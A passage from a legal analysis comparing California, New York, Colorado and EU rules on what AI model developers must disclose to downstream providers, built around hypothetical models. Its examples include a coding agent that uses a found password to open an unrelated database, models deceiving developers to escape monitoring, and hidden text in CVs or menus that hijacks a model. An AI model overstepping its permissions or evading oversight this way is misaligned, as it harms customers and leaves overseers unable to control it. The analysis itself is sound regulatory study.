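California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. In its opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

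Developers don't have to publish how much computation they used, so a customer who finds no report on a model may not know whether the developer broke the law or the model is below the threshold.

### What the public report contains

Suppose Bracken was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer is large. The developer must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the day it makes Bracken available for others to use or combine with their own software, as downstream providers do.

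Every frontier developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact it. This list is similar to the EU's Annex XII but shorter, and it has the same gap. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million could list "translation and programming assistance" as intended uses and add a ban on hacking, without disclosing how capable the model is at hacking.

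A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. The framework is a separate public document in which the developer describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The developer can put the whole report in a system card, as long as the card includes the required information.

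California's SB 53 is stricter than the Code of Practice about publishing summaries. It requires large developers to publish one for every new frontier model and every substantially modified version, although the framework lets each developer explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. The Code's signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary and no exception applies.

A summary can still be as vague as one under the Code. Bracken's developer might report that the model can exploit known flaws in unpatched software but falls below the developer's threshold for catastrophic risk. A competent engineer who read that would restrict the coding agent's network access. But the developer might instead report only that the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports but expressly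 doesn't require it.

### How large a danger has to be

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
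- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition covers a model's help to a person only when that help involves weapons. If a criminal used Bracken to write attack code and then directed the attack step by step, the attack might not meet the definition even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, because a human was supervising. The EU's Code is broader here because its cyber offence category includes helping people find and exploit software flaws.

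The definition fits coding agents well in one respect, because an agent that breaks into a server without permission is carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack and may also be evading its user's control. So the law covers Bracken's tendency to exceed its permissions as well as its hacking ability, whereas Article 53 of the AI Act mentions only capabilities and limitations. But the definition covers only harms much larger than those most customers need to know about. An agent that wiped a hospital supplier's records and caused $5 million of damage could bankrupt the company that built the agent, yet the model's developer could truthfully report no catastrophic risk if it foresaw only accidents of that size.

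### Redactions and misleading statements

California law allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must then describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the Code, signatories can cut material from a published summary without noting the omission. Under the California rule, the coding agent's maker would at least see that a passage on cyberattacks was missing and could ask about it.

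SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it appears to cover a salesperson's email to a single customer. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

If a developer describes Bracken as good at programming and doesn't mention attacks, the omission is harder to challenge because the developer has made no false statement. Selective statements are riskier. Suppose Bracken scored badly on a hacking test only because it refused half the tasks. A developer that published the score as evidence of safety, without mentioning the refusals, could well be misleading its readers. Even a misleading statement falls under the ban only if it concerns catastrophic risk. If a developer lied that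 Bracken had never exceeded its permissions in tests, the lie could matter enormously to the maker of a coding agent and still fall outside the ban if the incidents were minor.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A customer misled by a developer would have to rely on other law, such as contract law. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report.

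### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Legislators dropped that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis prepared for the Legislature.

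This is a loss for downstream providers. A developer's own engineers are often the first to use a new model as an agent for long stretches of ordinary work, so the developer's internal assessments are a likely place to find evidence that the model exceeds its permissions. OpenAI published evidence of this kind in its card for GPT-6 Astra, but SB 53 wouldn't have required it to.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Members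 of the public can report incidents too, so the coding agent's maker could report one involving Bracken, but it has no right to learn what others have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual overview the Office must publish from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

### New York's differences

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now follows California's law so closely that one transparency report could satisfy both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum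 penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The remaining differences are in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Large developers must describe their safety frameworks "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. Large developers must also file an ownership and contact statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A downstream provider could use the list to check whether its model's developer is large enough to have to publish a risk summary, but not whether a particular model is above the threshold.

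The new office can also make rules, and the act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to make developers publish warnings useful to their customers. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparably broad power.

### Did Colorado's duty survive?

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to covering what else a system could do, because it required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about known harmful or inappropriate uses. Its purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a recruitment tool marking down older applicants. Developers had to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination from a system's "intended and contracted uses", according to the Colorado General Assembly's 2025 act postponing the law from February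 to 30 June 2026.

Before that date, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law. LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, also confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

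According to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the 2024 law "will never take effect". That is right in practice, but on a literal reading the law's duties have applied since its start date of 30 June 2026, without anybody enforcing them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old provisions and enacts the new ones in a single section, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

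Colorado's replacement act still requires developers to give deployers a general statement of "intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses". Developers must also disclose known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which the system should not be used. The official summary on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page lists intended uses and known limitations but omits harmful uses. The act drops the earlier duty of care against discrimination, although developers and deployers can still be liable under existing anti-discrimination law.

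Enforcement may start late, and the timing may depend on a federal court. Jones Walker reports that a court order bars the Attorney General from starting enforcement for a specified period.

### How far Colorado's duty reaches

The new act applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. It expressly excludes routine scheduling, so it does not cover the dental booking assistant. It does not cover the coding agent either, because fixing bugs does not influence any of these decisions.

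Suppose another company uses Bracken to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers in Denver. The toolmaker is a developer under the act and has to warn those employers about known risks. If it knew that hidden text in a CV could make the tool rank an applicant first, it would have to tell them. It is doubtful whether it would also have to mention that the underlying model can write attack code. The phrase "known harmful uses" is broad enough to cover this, but the act is about decisions, and employers don't use a ranking tool to attack computers.

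Bracken's own developer may have no duty to disclose under Colorado's act. The act generally excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them in ordinary language, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for the decisions the act covers and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. The law firm ZwillGen expects this exclusion to cover most general-purpose chatbots. A component's developer is also exempt if it doesn't actually know that somebody has built the component into a covered system. Banning a use can therefore help remove the duty to disclose in Colorado, whereas Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act makes no such exception.

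Even if Bracken's developer marketed the model for recruitment, the act would direct the developer's documentation to the deployers, here the employers, and not to the toolmaker in between. The draft rules that the Attorney General filed in August 2026 are meant to fill this gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define a company that builds one covered system into another as a "midstream developer". Such a company must reasonably obtain the original developer's documentation and make it available to its own customers. The draft's example is a company that builds on other companies' large language models.

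This rule puts the burden of obtaining the documents on the toolmaker, which has less information than Bracken's developer. It doesn't expressly require the developer to hand them over, and in the example the toolmaker has to obtain them only "to the extent possible". The draft also cites the act's section on deployers' notices to consumers, presumably a mistake for the section on developers' documentation. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page invited comments until 26 October 2026, so the final rules may differ.

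The draft handles withholding much better. A developer could withhold required information only if it was a trade secret or the law protected it from disclosure, and would have to name the legal authority for withholding it. If a disclosure would reveal a trade secret, the developer would have to comply with the act in a way that didn't. Under such a rule, Bracken's developer could withhold its test prompts, but it couldn't use their secrecy to justify saying nothing about a known risk.

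### Four differences from the EU

| | EU, Article 53(1)(b) | California and New York | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information? | Downstream providers | The public, with some reports for the state alone | Deployers, and under the draft rules the companies in between |
| Is the trigger intended use or known danger? | Intended use in Annex XII; the article's "good understanding" may add known dangers | Intended use for all frontier developers; assessed danger for large ones | Intended use largely decides whether the act applies; developers must then disclose known harms |
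| Which dangers count? | The article doesn't say | Deaths or serious injuries of more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion | Harmful uses and risks of systems that help decide about people |
| Which models are covered? | General-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Any model in a covered system, whatever its size |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The contrast is fair for the EU's safety reports but omits the documentation that EU law requires for downstream providers. The European approach should suit these providers better, because a developer can tell a customer things it wouldn't publish. In practice, though, a public report with a definite minimum may be more useful to them than a private right to a "good understanding",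 because the meaning of that phrase is unsettled.

Publication also helps companies outside California, since a coding-agent maker in Lisbon can read the same report as one in San Francisco. Once Bracken's developer has published that its model can exploit software flaws, it can hardly tell a European customer that this is a trade secret.

Colorado's act requires disclosure of known harmful uses in just half a sentence. Adding the same words to Annex XII would help less than one might hope, because a harmful use is different from a capability. A developer could copy the list of forbidden uses from its acceptable use policy, which reveals little about what a particular model can do. California requires its large developers to report the results of an assessment, which makes it harder to reuse one text for every model.

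The European rule covers by far the most general-purpose models, since the European Commission's rough threshold of 10²³ operations is a thousandth of California's. If Sorrel's developer doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, Article 53(1)(b) is the only one of these provisions that might require it to tell the dental software company about the attack code. Whether it does for a product as limited as a booking assistant depends on how broadly a court reads "capabilities".

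## How can a downstream provider obtain more information?

A downstream provider can negotiate for disclosure in its contract or complain to the European Commission, but neither route guarantees that it will see the developer's test results. The maker of a high-risk system is in a stronger position, because the AI Act will require a written agreement between it and its model supplier. The Commission has wide powers to obtain information from developers, though most of what it learns stays with the authorities.

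Suppose a customer asks the coding agent built on Bracken to repair a payment page, and the agent takes a password from an old file and uses it to open an unrelated database. The company that builds the agent finds this in its logs and writes to Bracken's developer, as the Code of Practice allows, to ask what else Bracken did in tests without permission. The developer replies that it has nothing further to provide, but the company doesn't believe this.

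### Negotiating a clause

The company could ask the developer to add a promise to their contract:

> The developer has told the customer about every kind of case it knows of in which Bracken used access nobody had given it. The developer will report any new kind within 14 days.

With this clause, the company would no longer have to argue about what Article 53 means by "a good understanding". The clause would also cover later discoveries, and the company could sue for breach of contract if the developer's answer turned out to be false.

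Few small companies will get such a promise, since a developer with 50,000 business customers wants them all on the same terms. The company's best chance to get one is before it commits to Bracken, because a threat to switch isn't very credible once it has spent six months adapting its agent to the model.

A downstream provider may not have a contract with the developer. Companies often rent a model through a cloud service that hosts models from several developers (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). The cloud company can safely promise only what it has obtained from the developer.

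### The written agreement for high-risk systems

Suppose the automated examiner for programming courses also runs on Bracken. The examiner is probably high-risk, so Article 25(4) will apply to it from December 2027. Its maker and the supplier of any "AI model" inside it must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission marks Article 25(4) as amended by the July 2026 Omnibus, which added the words "AI model". Previously, it covered models only by implication. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, no EU institution had included the changes to Article 25 in its negotiating position, so there is probably little drafting history to help interpret them.

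The duty binds both the model provider and the examiner's maker. Schnurr argues that they can't waive it, although they can choose how to cooperate. Schnurr thinks the model provider must at least share any information that is relevant to compliance and that the maker can't reasonably find out by itself. Each request has to relate to a specific duty. A request for everything dangerous that Bracken can do would probably fail this test. The maker should be able to ask how often Bracken wrote attack code for testers posing as students, because Article 9 requires it to consider foreseeable misuse.

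A developer can avoid the duty by refusing to supply makers of high-risk systems, since Article 25(4) doesn't oblige it to do business with them. It is less clear whether it can keep selling to them and rely on terms that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr would generally accept such terms, unless the developer markets the model for high-risk uses or has knowingly accepted them. But Article 25(2) has such an exception and Article 25(4) doesn't, which suggests that legislators didn't intend one in Article 25(4). Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input. A company that supplies AI to others would benefit from a narrower duty.

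Schnurr also suggests that suppliers could send very sensitive information, such as security vulnerabilities, to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the maker. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this. It would also be a poor substitute for telling the examiner's maker, which can't block an attack it doesn't know about.

The paragraph exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. If Sorrel's developer released the model under an open licence, it would be exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b) but would still formally need a written agreement. But a company that had simply downloaded Sorrel might have trouble finding anyone to sign one.

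The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, free of charge. In June 2026, Schnurr still treated them as a possibility. The EU's existing model clauses for AI are for public bodies that buy AI systems. Official terms for model suppliers would help small companies most, because a developer would find it awkward to call the AI Office's wording unreasonable. The coding agent's maker could propose them too, even though Article 25(4) probably doesn't cover its product.

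### Complaining to the Commission

Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain about a model provider. The legal definition of a downstream provider, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, covers a company whose AI system integrates a model, whether its own or one supplied by another company under a contract. The dental practice and other deployers therefore can't complain under Article 89(2). A company that is still choosing a model may not be able to either, because the definition doesn't mention companies that "intend to integrate" a model, although Article 53 entitles them to its documentation. A developer could withhold a warning when it would be most useful, and the company might have no right to complain until it had built the product.

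According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the provider has infringed them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that the company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. The company emails a signed form, in any official EU language, with whatever evidence it has.

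Omissions are hard to prove. The coding agent's maker can send the log with the password, its part of the Model Documentation Form, its question and the developer's reply. These would show that Bracken did something the developer hadn't disclosed, but not that the developer knew about it. The company would be wise to repeat the task a few hundred times before sending this evidence, in case its own software was at fault.

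The company can't complain anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for 10 years after closing a file, and that the provider under investigation can see the file to defend itself. A small company may not want to accuse the supplier it depends on. An employee of Bracken's developer could report the test results anonymously through the Commission's whistleblower tool, and would have much better evidence than the company.

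Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain about any infringement of the Act, but the Commission's channel accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55. If Bracken's developer refused to sign a written agreement under Article 25(4), the channel wouldn't accept a complaint about that from the examiner's maker, even though Article 89(2) covers it. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* wouldn't help either, because it is only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively. The maker would have to present the refusal as a breach of Article 53(1)(b), or go to a national authority.

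### What the Commission can make a developer do

A complainant gets a reference number, but the Commission's page gives no deadline for a decision. The AI Office may begin by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. The Commission's pages for *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out those powers.

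| Power | What the Commission can do | What the coding agent's maker might get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Nothing directly |
| Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Nothing directly |
| Article 93 | Require the developer to comply with Article 53, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Corrected documentation, or the loss of the model |
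| Article 101 | Fine the developer | Nothing directly |

Article 93 matters most to the company because the Commission could use it to make the developer rewrite the documentation it gives customers. The article uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores such a request risks a fine.

Article 92 would reveal the most. The AI Office can use it when a developer's documents aren't enough to assess compliance, so it could test even Sorrel, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and source code. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they tested. They could find out how often Bracken uses passwords it comes across, but the company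 that complained would have no right to their results.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the infringement was intentional or negligent. The meaning of "capabilities" is unsettled, so a developer with a respectable legal argument that Article 53 covers only intended tasks could say that it had made a reasonable mistake. An order under Article 93 to correct the documentation doesn't depend on fault, so it is a more realistic goal for a first case.

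The procedure gives the accused developer far more rights than the complainant. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and can then ask for access to the file. The complainant can comment before the Commission closes proceedings that began with its complaint, but this doesn't help if the Commission never opens proceedings. Under the rules, anyone who volunteers documents is also treated as having agreed to let the developer access them, so the complainant should mark its business secrets clearly.

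### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler dates the Commission's first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, but Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) doesn't give the date they were sent.

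Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the questions mainly covered two subjects, the safety and security of models, and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for digital policy, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq's figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright group alone is probably the total for both groups. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

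None of these accounts mentions information owed to downstream providers. Some questions may have touched on it, because Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation. But it clearly wasn't one of the Commission's main subjects. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had told the companies how outside evaluations of their models should work, which could eventually help downstream providers if the evaluators publish their findings.

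### Through a national authority

The European Commission's *Article 75* page describes how a national authority investigating a high-risk system can obtain information about the model inside it. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request only if it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information and still cannot finish its investigation. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant to whether the system breaks the rules.

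This route is unattractive for the examiner's maker, because the maker is the company under investigation. The authority also has to keep the information confidential, and nothing in Article 75 entitles the maker to see it. The maker might still learn the conclusion from an order against its product, because EU market surveillance law requires authorities to state the exact grounds for such an order. An authority ordering the examiner's withdrawal might explain that students can make it attack other systems, but the maker would then learn this only when it had to withdraw the product. The route isn't open for the coding agent unless the agent counts as high-risk.

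### When somebody gets hurt

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It works through national laws and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It expressly treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A model inside a product probably counts as a component, although the directive doesn't name general-purpose models.

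Suppose the prankster's hidden line makes the menu translator mark every dish as free of nuts, and a diner with an allergy ends up in hospital. The diner could sue both the translator's maker and Bracken's developer. agentliability-eu's *AI liability chain* explains that when several parties contributed to the same damage, the injured person can recover compensation from any of them. The company that pays may then be able to seek a contribution from the other.

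A court would ask whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. It would consider the instructions, the warnings and reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. A warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe, so Bracken's developer couldn't protect itself just by listing every danger it could think of.

The directive still gives the developer a reason to warn its customers. A component manufacturer isn't liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. If the developer had warned customers that Bracken may obey instructions hidden in text, and told them to filter the text first, it could argue that the translator's maker had designed it badly. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had known about the problem and kept quiet. Secrecy is also risky because a court can order a defendant to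 disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply.

A developer's lawyers might reply that a written warning proves the developer knew about the danger. That worry makes more sense in a negligence case, where knowledge can establish fault, than under the directive, where the diner doesn't have to prove fault.

The directive does little about the dangers that most concern the coding agent's maker. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. If the agent broke into a business customer's server and wiped the accounts, the customer would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.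 If Sorrel were such a model, a company that built a defective product on it could be liable but couldn't use the directive to recover any of the cost from Sorrel's developer.

### Changing the rules

The EU could settle what developers owe downstream providers without waiting for a court, in any of four ways.

| Change | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act amending Annex XII | Add a binding item on known dangerous capabilities | The European Parliament or the Council can block it |
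| Revised Code of Practice or Form | Add an entry for test findings that affect customers | Binds only companies that sign |
| Harmonised standard | Specify in detail what the documentation must contain | Could protect developers that say too little |
| Commission guidance | Explain what "capabilities" covers | Courts don't have to follow it |

A delegated act would be the most direct solution. The Commission can adopt one by itself under Article 53(6), after which the Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. The new item could be as short as "known capabilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm in the types of system listed in 1(a)". This would cover both of Bracken's findings for coding agents without requiring the developer to warn providers of menu-translation tools about hacking. Legislators could have made such a change in the July 2026 Omnibus but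 did not.

A harmonised standard could help or harm downstream providers. The European Commission's text of Article 53(4) lets model providers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published. The standard would carry a presumption of conformity, which the Code lacks. If it copied the current Form, which has an entry for intended uses but none for test results, Bracken's developer would have a stronger defence than it has now. The Commission's original 2023 request to the European standards bodies was about high-risk systems, so a standard on model documentation would need separate work.

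Guidance is the route with the clearest sign of progress. The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal (available through IPEX) lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain as in preparation. These could settle whether a developer can avoid Article 25(4) by banning high-risk use, and how much the examiner's maker can ask for. Unless they also interpret Article 53(1)(b), the coding agent's maker won't learn from them whether Bracken's developer should have mentioned the passwords.
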